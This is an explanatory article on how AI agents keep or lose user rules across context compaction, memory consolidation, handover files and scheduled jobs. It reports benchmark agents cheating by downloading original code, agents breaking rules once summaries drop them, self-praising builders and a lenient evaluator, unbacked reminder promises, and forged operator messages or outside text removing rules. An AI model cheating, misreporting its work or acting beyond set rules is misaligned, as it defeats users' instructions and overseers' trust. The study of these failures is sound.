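Newer models in realistic work show the same pattern, though some omit far fewer rules than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* followed coding agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5. But the agents that cheated started before their first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain when the cheating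 began.

The study also suggests that rules are easily lost because a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule, even if it then does the work incorrectly. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from its files, while a rule the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. That would explain why summaries of real coding sessions lost instructions about how to work much more often than requirements for features. The summaries also dropped 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

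ConstraintRot gives reason to doubt that rewording, rather than shortening, is what destroys a standing rule. Cutting off the oldest messages rewords nothing, yet it led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summaries by a language model. Keeping the oldest turn as well as the newest ones led to no violations, because the rule was in the oldest turn. That method would presumably fail for a rule that the user added halfway through. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests that rewording is the cause, citing an experiment in which coding agents solved as many problems when old tool results were replaced with placeholders as when they were summarised. But the experiment measured solved problems rather than rule violations, and both methods left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost a rule stated there.

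Rewording causes a different failure, in which a rule stays in the summary but its meaning changes. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) traced 35 failed runs of an agent using OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which has a section for constraints. In 15 runs, the summary misstated the task. One user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for, even though the user's original request was still in the context window. In another five runs, the summariser invented something for the agent to deliver. A checker that scanned summaries only for missing rules wouldn't catch either kind of error.

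Text from outside, such as a web page or document that the agent reads, can also induce a summariser to leave a rule out.

### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is pinning, which is similar in principle to Wang and colleagues' constraint extractor. The harness restores the rule's exact wording, then also checks that the context still contains the rule's full meaning. Pinning doesn't change the model or its tools.

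Pinning the rules brought violations after compaction back to 0% for all seven models and every compaction method Chen tried. Adding 15 unrelated rules didn't weaken the effect. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

An agent that refused everything would also score 0%, so Chen gave three models similar requests that the rules allowed, such as a purchase below the limit. They completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with it left in an ordinary, uncompacted history. Pinning may have made the rule's boundary clearer, though with 84 episodes per condition, it is less certain that pinning helped than that it did no harm.

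Pinning still fails in some cases. When a message falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that only the operator could change reduced this to 10%. The model receives both the rule and its supposed withdrawal as text, and can't reliably distinguish a genuine update from a forged one. Chen thinks doing so requires a trusted channel outside the conversation.

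The harness also has to recognise a rule before pinning it, and Chen's method covers only rules that it can quote. To test recognition, Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised all of the commands but only 62% of the plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". An office agent could also miss "My manager signs off everything that goes to clients", which contains no "never" or "must".

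Their own system sorts every line by type before compaction and pins the rules and procedures. It kept 96% of the rules over five rounds, counting only lines it had classified as rules. If the pinned lines no longer fit, the system marks the result as unsafe, which is better than silently dropping some of them.

### When notes lose their source

Notes outside the context window go through a similar process. Many agents consolidate their memory by having a model distil past conversations into short notes and merge them with older ones. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called authority collapse, in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the conditions its source placed on its use. Suppose a user says, "I live in Seattle", and in another conversation a third party reports the same thing about the user. Both can become the note "The user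 lives in Seattle", although only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the user's profile.

In the report errand, a colleague might write, "I think the manager is fine with it." If consolidation turns this into "Manager approved the report", a later session has a clear trigger for sending it. Compaction risked losing a condition the user had set, while consolidation here makes a condition look met when it isn't. Consolidation can similarly record an agent's own suggestion as the user's decision.

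Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories, mostly from simulated customer service. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in only one. They ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, at least one claim gained authority it shouldn't have. The remaining combination discarded all 350 unauthorised claims.

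On average, the notes omitted 74% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8% with their limits intact and gave 18% too much authority. When the researchers required the model to keep the claim, the share given too much authority rose to 56%. Telling the model to also preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced that share to 10%. A memory system may therefore look safe only because it omits such claims, and improving its recall could reveal that it gives them too much authority.

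When notes omitted the source, agents took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4% of the matching cases, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Naming the source in the note's text reduced prohibited actions only to 40.5%. A separate label giving the note's authority reduced them to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the note also named its source. But the label works only if the model follows it, and GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33% of cases when the label was correct but the text omitted the source.

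The researchers also tested the whole process with a model assigning the labels. Prohibited actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. Success was low partly because the notes had kept only 256 of the 350 claims that users had stated themselves, and labeling can't restore claims lost in consolidation.

Repeated merging can remove other conditions too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models sometimes generalised a lesson until it no longer included the circumstances in which it applied, which are the equivalent of a stored commitment's trigger. The lesson then interfered with neighbouring tasks.

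## Coding agents that leave files for the next session

A memory system that keeps rewriting its notes can lose the conditions attached to them. Developers of coding agents often use a more durable record, a set of files in a fixed format that each session reads at the start and updates before it ends. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness built around such files.

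Its main example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which takes many context windows. Anthropic compares the agents doing this work to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Compaction did not fully solve this problem. Given only a one-line request, even Claude Opus 4.5 running in a loop with compaction failed to build a production-quality application.

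### One setup session, then one feature at a time

The harness gives the first session its own prompt. That session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, prepares the project for the sessions that follow. It leaves four things behind:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application on a development server;
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each agent has done;
- `feature_list.json`, a list of everything the finished application must do;
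- a first commit in git, the software programmers use to save successive versions of a project.

The feature list expands the short request into specific requirements. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 requirements, all marked as failing at the start. One entry describes a button that opens a new conversation. It lists five steps for testing the button, from going to the main page to confirming that the new conversation appears in the sidebar, and ends with the field `"passes": false`.

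All later sessions share a second prompt, which asks the agent to make incremental progress and leave the project in good order. Suppose 60 of 200 features work and a new session begins with an empty history. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in, then reads the progress file and the feature list. besthub.dev's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* reproduces a log of these opening steps.
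2. The agent runs `init.sh` to start the application, and can see whether the previous session left it working.
3. It picks one feature that the list still marks as failing and writes the code.
4. It tests the feature in the running application.
5. If the feature works, the agent changes `passes` to `true`, commits the code to git and adds an entry to the progress file.

If the context window fills up halfway through step 3, the next session still has the last commit, the log and 140 features marked as failing. The agent may have to redo some work, but it can tell from these records what the project is for.

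Anthropic designed the files around failures it had seen in earlier runs.

| Failure | How it happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting everything at once | The agent tried to build the whole application in one go and ran out of context; the next session found half-built, undocumented features | The agent does one feature at a time, and the progress file and git history show what it finished |
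| Declaring victory early | A later session saw that a lot already worked and declared the job done | The feature list shows what is still missing |
| Marking untested work as done | The agent ticked off features without checking that they worked for a user | Each feature comes with steps for testing it |

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary of Anthropic's post, explains that an agent might test small pieces of code separately and miss that the interface is broken. According to ZenML, whose website collects case studies of deployed AI, the agents therefore also tested in a browser, using tools such as Puppeteer, which lets a program click through web pages.

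Each entry in the feature list is a small written commitment. The description gives the action, `passes` gives the status, and the steps list what must be true before an agent may mark the entry as done. Entries have no trigger because every unfinished feature is due now. This makes the coding job much easier than the office errand. The coding agent can start on any failing item, while an agent with a note about the quarterly report still has to recognise Thursday's approval when it comes.

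The status is the weak point, since the agent that writes a feature also decides whether it passes. If it wrongly leaves a feature at `false`, a later session repeats some work, but if it wrongly enters `true`, later sessions have no reason to check that feature again. Marking every feature as failing at the start at least makes the less harmful mistake the default.

The harness can also repeat its instructions at the start of each session. In February 2026, Anthropic described a script that runs Claude in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same prompt file as soon as the last one ends. Any rule in that file is therefore in the context window every time, whatever happened in the previous session. The script also turns off Claude's requests for permission, so the engineer who wrote it warns others to run it in a container, a sealed-off environment, rather than on their own machine.

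### What the 2026 follow-up changed

In March 2026, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran described a newer design in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*. The design has three agents, which communicate by writing files for each other. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through it as a user would and grades the result.

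The evaluator decides whether the builder's work passes. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that it is easier to make a separate agent strict than to make the builder self-critical. In early runs, though, the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to compare its logs with his own judgement and rewrite its instructions several times before it graded reasonably.

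The first version divided the work into sprints, each covering one feature. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for a video-game maker's level editor had 27 criteria. A sprint failed if the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria. These contracts resemble the commitments between two parties that Levesque and colleagues studied, because the agents agree in advance on what counts as done and the generator can't release itself from the agreement.

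To test the full harness, Rajasekaran gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that worked, with some rough edges, at more than 20 times the cost. Because this was only one application, judged by hand by the harness's developer, we can't infer much about how often the harness would do better. But the single agent's application failed at its central function, and an evaluator that tries to play the game will catch that sort of fault.

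The follow-up also explains why the 2025 harness used full resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, which engineers call context anxiety. Compaction shortened the history but didn't stop this. Starting a new agent with an empty window did, provided that a handover file recorded the state of the work and the next steps. This required extra software, tokens and waiting time. A full reset also makes the handover file the only link between sessions, so anything missing from it is lost, but a developer can open the file and see exactly what the next agent will know.

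Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as its example of how assumptions about a model built into a harness can become outdated. With Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer, he also removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the application after the build instead of after every feature. In a test with a browser-based music studio, the generator worked coherently for over two hours, and the whole run took about four hours and cost about $124. The evaluator still found a recording button that didn't record anything.

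Anthropic removed the parts of the system that helped a model get through a long session, since a better model can work longer without losing coherence. It kept the planner, which writes down what the session is for, because even a better model can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight from the short request and built fewer features.

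Other evidence suggests that stronger models need less help with the process. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang from the inbox experiment) compared 176 matched settings across four models. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money. Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, reports that Claude models from Opus 5 onwards check their work without being asked, and that Anthropic now advises developers to delete instructions to double-check. On a small benchmark of 44 customer-support tickets, telling Claude Opus 5.5 to look up each order again after a refund or escalation raised the cost by about 23% without improving the results. Having another model review every tool call raised the cost by about 89%, also with no gain in accuracy.

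That is decent evidence that routine checks are often wasteful on routine work. But a mistake that happens one time in a hundred could easily not show up in 44 tickets, and a developer may still want every call reviewed if one of them can delete a customer's data.

### Instruction files that the harness loads again

Progress files and feature lists mostly record what to build. Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate file, CLAUDE.md, in the project's folder for standing instructions about how to work. A user might write there that the agent must run the tests before every commit, or must leave a certain folder alone.

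In Claude Code, a user can run /compact to replace the conversation so far with a summary. Anthropic's documentation has a troubleshooting entry called "Instructions seem lost after /compact". Instructions in CLAUDE.md remain on disk, so the harness can reload them word for word, but instructions the user gave only in conversation are lost unless the summary includes them.

Reloading the file is a form of pinning. Recognising which sentences are rules is difficult for software, but nobody has to train a model to do it here because the user has already put the rules in the file. Reloading wouldn't have helped Yue unless she had written her instruction in such a file before the inbox job began, and people don't usually do that for a rule that applies to one afternoon's work.

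Reloading CLAUDE.md restores its text but doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow it. The same troubleshooting list has an entry for this problem and another for files that have grown too large. The whole file takes up space after every compaction, and if a user adds every passing preference to it, the important rules will eventually be easy to overlook.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also sends the developer's program a message called `compact_boundary` after each compaction, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the program can at least detect when a rule may have been lost.

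### How much the files save

Anthropic's posts show that agents can finish large projects across many resets, but not how much each reset costs them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, published in October 2026 by Jeanne Salle, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues, measured this on three kinds of long task:

- PaperBench, in which an agent writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper;
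- ProgramBench, in which it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't see;
- PostTrainBench, in which it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

The researchers used the same open-source harness, OpenCode, and varied the threshold for compacting the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. At 380,000, all three averaged two or fewer. If each compaction destroyed something the agent needed, scores should have been lower at lower thresholds.

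Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, each had similar scores on PaperBench and ProgramBench at every threshold. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a million-token window, but it compacted too rarely to draw much from its results. PostTrainBench scores varied too much from run to run to support a conclusion.

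GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did score lower on PaperBench at the lowest threshold (0.38) than at 260,000 tokens and above (about 0.60). On ProgramBench, where nearly all the agent's progress is in its files, its score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves more easily afterwards, or that models with long windows may have had more training in continuing after a compaction, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

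These scores cover only runs that ended in a valid submission. Invalid submissions were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, but no compaction method consistently produced more of them than the others.

To test whether agents would do better if nothing were lost, the researchers saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and told the agent, in the summary, where to find it. They also tried methods that discard more than usual. The table shows how these methods affected PaperBench scores at the lowest threshold, compared with an ordinary summary written by the same model.

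| Change to the compaction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the full history to a file | Little change | Little change | 0.38 to about 0.24 |
| Removed older reasoning before summarising | Little change | 0.59 to 0.43 | Little change |
| Had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | Little change | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |

Saving everything didn't help any of the models. Each figure comes from about six runs, two for each of three papers, so the apparent harm to GPT-5.3-Codex may be partly noise. But Wang's comparison of harnesses also found no improvement in accuracy when a harness removed old material and let the models retrieve it, which they rarely did.

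A feature list and a full archive are both files outside the context window, but agents use them differently. A feature list is short, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. An archive of several hundred thousand tokens is useful only if the agent suspects something is missing and knows roughly what to look for. If a summary leaves out the rule against using the internet, the agent has no particular reason to search the archive for it.

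The other two rows show that files don't hold everything. GPT-5.4 did worse when the harness threw away its earlier reasoning, even though its code was still on disk. Code shows what an agent decided, but often not why, or which alternatives it tried and rejected.

Salle and colleagues' agents mostly had the files that their work produced. For the newer models, those files and a summary were enough. The study didn't test a progress file or a feature list like Anthropic's, but its results suggest that a progress file might add less today than in 2025, at least on a programming task where the agent can run the code to see what works.

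### Why progress survives and rules don't

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if its summary repeats them. The agent was told to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in that summary.

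The average number of rules lost rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Losses varied greatly between models.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The model Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary stated each rule. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as stated when it wasn't, so the true losses are probably slightly higher.

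Salle and colleagues attribute the steady rise to repeated compaction. That must be part of the explanation, but the averages at different points in a run don't cover the same mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6, which kept most of the rules, averaged only about five or six compactions at the two lowest thresholds, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost nearly all of them, often went on much longer. The later averages therefore give more weight to models that lose more rules, and the loss within a single run is probably less steep than the rise from 0.92 to 2.65.

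Some agents cheated, for example by downloading the original source code or submitting a thin wrapper that ran the original program. They had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have prompted them. Cheating may even have led to the rules being lost, since an agent already building on downloaded code has little reason to write "no internet access" in its summary. ProgramBench is good evidence that summaries lose rules, but ConstraintRot is much better evidence of how agents behave afterward, because its agents followed the rules until a summary omitted them.

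Benchmark tasks also have a fixed goal and no user who changes it. To see what happens in ordinary use, the researchers took 44 real Claude Code sessions with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and judged that the next summaries preserved 81% of them. A judge from a different model family put the figure at about 75%.

Summaries dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a warning that the program should display under some condition. But they dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file unchanged. The last two rates are probably based on a few dozen constraints each, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but both are far above 6.2%.

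If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can still find it in the code. But if the summary omits the user's instruction to leave a folder alone, the agent can't recover that instruction by rereading the project, because a folder it deliberately didn't touch looks the same as one it hasn't got to yet.

Coding scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a harness preserves rules, because an agent can lose every instruction about how to work and still produce a program that passes the tests. Martin reports that Claude Code dropped more than 80% of its system prompt for newer models, including many fixed rules, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. If those evaluations resemble PaperBench or ProgramBench, they show that the agents still write good code but little about how they behave in situations that the old rules covered.

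### Why real sessions kept 81% and ConPACT 17%

The 81% looks hard to reconcile with ConPACT's average of 17%, because both figures measure whether the summary still contains instructions that users want an agent to keep following.

A small part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a constraint. Feature requirements made up 35.7% of the constraints in the real sessions, while ConPACT excludes anything that belongs to the task itself. Without the feature requirements, the real sessions would still have kept about 74% of their constraints, and even the two categories that fared worst kept about 64%.

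Wang and colleagues collected coding constraints from real users, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them.

The choice of summariser probably matters more. ConPACT's average includes two crude methods and several small models. On ProgramBench, every model got the same rules in the same place, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries kept about 9% of them on average, GPT-5.4's kept 41% and Claude Opus 4.6's kept 83%. Changing the model alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two studies.

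The position of the instructions may explain some of the rest. ConPACT normally states a rule once, at the start of a long history, where a summary is most likely to lose it. Users of coding agents give instructions throughout a session and repeat the ones the agent ignores. The standards also differ slightly, since ConPACT required a constraint to remain as an instruction, while in the real sessions it counted as preserved if the summary stated or clearly implied it.

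So 81% is a reasonable estimate for everything a user asks of a coding agent in an interactive session, over one compaction. It is too optimistic for a prohibition stated once before the user leaves the agent to work alone. The ProgramBench figures are a closer estimate for that case, and they vary by model, from usually keeping such rules to nearly always losing them.

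## Assistants woken by a clock, a periodic check or an event

A coding agent's unfinished features are all due now, so it only needs to read the list of them in each session. A personal assistant may have nothing to do until Thursday, and if no session is running then, ordinary software has to start one. A scheduler starts the agent at a time set in advance. A periodic check, or heartbeat, starts it every half hour or so to look for anything due. When something happens, such as a message arriving, an event hook starts the agent or adds text to a session already running.

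OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, has used clocks, periodic checks and events to wake itself. Its developers changed these mechanisms a lot during 2026, so some of what follows describes versions they have since replaced.

### What the scheduler stores and what it loads

The scheduler is part of the Gateway, a program that has to stay running on the user's computer or server. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the Gateway keeps every job in a database, so jobs survive a restart. They also survive any context reset, because the database is outside the context window.

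Each job has a schedule and a payload, which is what the Gateway runs when the job is due. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of schedule:

- a single date and time;
- a fixed interval;
- a cron expression, a compact notation for recurring times that programmers have used for decades;
- the end of a command that the Gateway is watching;
- new lines of output from a program that keeps running.

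The payload can be text for the agent to act on, or a fixed command or script that runs without starting an agent session. When the agent runs, its context depends on a setting described in OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*.

| Where the job runs | What the agent can see of earlier work |
|---|---|
| Main session | Everything still in the agent's main conversation |
| Current conversation | A limited stretch of recent messages from the chat where the user created the job |
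| Isolated session | No earlier conversation, only the job's own text |
| Named session | Whatever earlier runs in the same session left there |

The harness also loads standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, unless the job skips them. Suppose a user types a rule like Yue's into a chat, such as "show me drafts before you send anything", and later schedules an isolated job that sends email. The job starts without the rule, even though no compaction has taken place. The rule would reach the agent if the user had put it in a file the job loads or repeated it in the job.

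Code does enforce one kind of limit. A job an agent creates can use only the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent can't add more later. At the start of an isolated run, the agent is also told that nobody is there to answer questions, so its final reply has to be the finished result. If the agent replies only with something like "on it", the harness prompts it once more for the result before delivering anything.

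### One reminder from request to delivery

Suppose a user in London writes, "Remind me on 1 February at 4 p.m. to check the automations docs draft." OpenClaw's *Automations* gives a command for this reminder, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. The model recognises the request and calls the scheduling tool with the local date, time and time zone.
2. The Gateway converts the time to UTC, the world's reference time, and saves the job.
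3. For weeks, the user can close conversations and the harness can compact them without affecting the job.
4. At 4 p.m. on 1 February, the Gateway adds "Reminder: check the automations docs draft" to the agent's main session and wakes the agent.
5. The model reads this text and writes a message, which goes to the chat that the session last used.
6. The Gateway records the outcome and deletes the job if it succeeded. If delivery failed, or the Gateway can't tell whether it worked, it switches the job off and keeps it for the user to inspect.

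The model is responsible only for the first and fifth steps. At the fifth, it doesn't have to remember anything, because the instructions are already in its context. The first step is the risky one, because none of the others happen if the model doesn't call the tool.

The reminder can still get lost if the Gateway restarts after queuing the text but before the agent picks it up. The Gateway then records a failure and doesn't send the reminder again. But if a restart interrupts a scheduled job in which the agent does work, and the result hasn't been delivered, the Gateway normally retries the job once and prompts the agent to check what it had already done. OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that an interrupted action happens exactly once, so an agent that had just sent an email could send it again.

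A scheduler that retries jobs misses fewer commitments but repeats some actions. A repeated reminder is only a nuisance, but a repeated payment is much worse, so it makes sense to set the retry rule separately for each kind of job.

### The heartbeat and its checklist

Many commitments have no set time. The user waiting for a manager to approve the quarterly report doesn't know when the email will come. In January 2026, OpenClaw handled such commitments by waking the agent in its main session every 30 minutes by default, according to its *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The default prompt told the agent to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, if there was one, to "consider outstanding tasks", and to check up on the user sometimes during the day.

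The code guaranteed only the wake-up. The model had to find the commitment in the checklist or the conversation, look for the approval, judge whether "fine by me" counted, and stay quiet if nothing was due. Leaving these decisions to the model is useful when a trigger is hard to specify. But a check every half hour means 48 model calls a day, most of which will find nothing, and each call could raise a false alarm. Users could skip the calls by leaving the file empty, according to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*. PM-Bench measures whether periodic checks help.

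In August 2026, OpenClaw still recommended heartbeats for inbox and calendar checks, where approximate timing is acceptable and the full conversation helps, and scheduled jobs for anything that needed an exact time. Version 2026.8.1, released that month, moved heartbeats into the scheduler and stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md. Users with an existing checklist had to run a command to convert it. If they upgraded without doing so, their checklist stayed on disk but the heartbeat no longer used it.

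Periodic checks are now ordinary jobs, each with its own small checklist. Users can restrict a check to certain hours, skip it when the checklist is empty, or have it wait until the agent is idle. OpenClaw warns that the last option may postpone the check indefinitely on a busy agent.

The same release removed an experiment called inferred commitments, in which OpenClaw looked for likely follow-ups in conversations and saved them without a request from the user. *Concepts 导读*, a Chinese guide that quotes the old documentation, says each record included a period when the follow-up was due and a short suggested message. The guide adds that the heartbeat delivered these messages, while the scheduler handled exact reminders. Upgrading deleted the saved follow-ups, even though they had survived context resets. OpenClaw's *Automation* now tells users to create explicit jobs instead.

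A heartbeat that relies on the conversation is also more vulnerable to compaction than a stored job. OpenClaw prompts the model to save notes before compaction, but this helps only if the model identifies what is important. In VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, one of OpenClaw's maintainers says that this step needs enough spare room in the context window and that most users never check whether it works.

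### Conditions, keywords and hooks

For the quarterly report, a condition watcher is probably better than a heartbeat. The watcher is a short script that the scheduler runs at intervals of at least 30 seconds, and the agent starts only if the script's condition is met. OpenClaw's example watches the automated tests on a software project. The script compares their current state with the state saved after the last check, so it doesn't rely on the model's memory, and no model call is needed when nothing has changed.

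A script could wait for a new email from the manager, and the model could then decide whether the email is an approval. The script has to work correctly, though. OpenClaw warns that a watcher that reports nothing when its own check fails "looks healthy while broken".

A different mechanism handles events in conversation. A user might ask, "When someone mentions the launch checklist, remind me to confirm the rollback owner." OpenClaw's *Standing intents* explains that the agent stores this instruction with trigger entries made up of keywords. Before later replies, the harness checks the incoming message against these entries without using a model. If the message contains every word of at least one entry, the harness adds the instruction to the model's context, hidden from the user. By default, an instruction can come up at most three times, at least 24 hours apart. It expires after 90 days,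 and only an explicit cancellation ends it sooner.

Keyword matching takes little compute and is predictable, but it is literal: an instruction with the keyword "approved" would miss "fine by me" and match "not approved yet". By default, the instruction also applies only to messages from the person who created it, in the same channel, so the manager's approval wouldn't trigger it until the user widened the scope. The status can also mislead, because the record is marked "done" after three matches even if nobody has confirmed the rollback owner.

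OpenClaw's hooks are more general. They let a developer run code when a session starts over, when compaction happens or when messages pass through. Plugins can also intercept the agent's tool calls, so a plugin could add the approval step that Yue's agent lacked.

| Mechanism | Handled by code while the Gateway runs | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Keeping the job, starting it and recording the result | Creating the job when asked; doing the work |
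| Heartbeat | Waking the agent at intervals | Finding what is due; staying quiet otherwise |
| Condition watcher | Running the check and starting the agent on a match | Often, writing the script; doing the work |
| Standing intent | Matching words and inserting the instruction | Choosing the words; following the instruction |

### Other assistants

Anthropic's Claude Tag lets people give Claude jobs from their chat channels, including scheduled jobs, which Anthropic calls routines. In Anthropic's example, Claude reads the open threads in a channel at 9 a.m. every weekday and posts a line on each, skipping any that someone has marked with a tick. People and Claude can both see the tick, so Claude doesn't have to remember a thread's status from the day before. A routine has the same permissions as a request typed into the channel.

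Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both from 2026, are meant to follow up on a user's goals over time. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes both as running continuously in the background but relying largely on users to state their goals.

### A promise with no job behind it

An agent can say "I'll remind you" without calling the scheduling tool. No software will then start the agent when the reminder is due, even if the promise is still in its context. The user has no reason to doubt the promise.

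*Agents Batch Everything Unless You Tell Them Not To*, a post on a personal blog, describes a real case in which a user asked an OpenClaw agent to report each pull request (a proposed code change) as soon as it was ready. The pull requests were to be announced by another agent, Mel, and the OpenClaw agent replied, "Got it. I'll ping you here as soon as Mel posts PR_READY". But the same message ended with a note that the agent hadn't scheduled anything.

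OpenClaw's harness adds that kind of note when a reply contains phrases that sound like a promise to follow up, but the agent hasn't successfully created a job in the same turn. The harness doesn't create the missing job, but the user learns about the problem immediately rather than when the reminder fails to arrive.

The first version warned too often. An agent might say "I'll ping you when it's done" when a job from an earlier turn was already monitoring the task. A later change, *fix(reply): suppress unscheduled-reminder note when session already has active cron*, makes the harness check for active jobs in the same session before it adds the note. As described, the change doesn't check that the job matches the promise. If a conversation already has a daily weather report scheduled, the agent could promise to follow up on an invoice, schedule nothing, and get no warning. The August release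 also fixed false warnings after compaction.

A stricter approach would be to have the agent confirm a reminder only by quoting the saved job. OpenClaw does something close to this when a user keeps asking for the same task and the agent offers to schedule it. The agent restates the schedule and the task in plain words. Once the user agrees, it creates the job, runs it immediately as a test, and removes it if the test fails. The job is active from the start because, according to OpenClaw, the scheduler reports failing jobs but doesn't supervise disabled ones, so a disabled job could wait forever for confirmation.

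### Jobs that start without what they need

A scheduled job can start on time and still fail because the agent lacks context. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the Hermes agent, warns that scheduled jobs begin with no memory of the current chat, so their prompts must contain everything the agent needs. An agent starting a new session couldn't act on "Follow up with her about the thing we discussed" because it couldn't tell who or what the prompt meant. OpenClaw reduced this problem in August by giving jobs tied to a conversation some of the recent messages from that conversation, but the relevant message may be older than those.

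Missing context can also produce a wrong answer that looks complete. *Why Your OpenClaw Agent Only Remembered One Day of Work* describes a weekly recap in which the agent reported that only one daily note existed, although there were four in the folder. The job's prompt had told the agent to carry out "weekly maintenance" according to another file, instead of naming the notes it should read. The job had run on schedule, so checking whether it ran wouldn't have revealed the error.

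A job's result also has to reach someone. OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* describes jobs that ran but delivered nothing, for example because the destination was missing or invalid. OpenClaw now records separately whether a job ran, whether its result arrived and whether the whole request succeeded.

### Late, at the wrong hour, or twice

A scheduler on a personal computer can't start jobs while the computer is off. In CoCo Desktop, an assistant from the data company Snowflake, local jobs run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. When the user reopens the app, it runs the latest missed occurrence of each job and discards older ones. OpenClaw also catches up on missed jobs by default. Users can set it to skip missed occurrences of recurring jobs, but it still runs missed one-off jobs.

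Whether to run every missed job or only the latest depends on the commitment. A user back from a week's holiday needs only the latest morning briefing. But if each daily run was supposed to send a different customer's invoice, running only the latest would leave the others unsent. Snowflake also offers jobs that run on its own servers while the user's computer is off.

Time zones cause a less visible error. OpenClaw's command line treats a one-off time without a zone as UTC, but it treats a cron expression without one as being in the zone of the computer running the Gateway. A user in New York who schedules a one-off January reminder for 9 a.m. without a zone will get it at 4 a.m. In chat, the agent can avoid this error by passing the zone to the scheduler along with the local time, if the model gets the zone right.

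The opposite error is a job that never runs. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* explains how this could happen in Hermes when a user sets a job to one time zone and the profile uses another. Code meant to repair schedules after a time zone change could treat a due job as if it were still in the future and move it to its next occurrence. This could happen again at every occurrence, without an error message.

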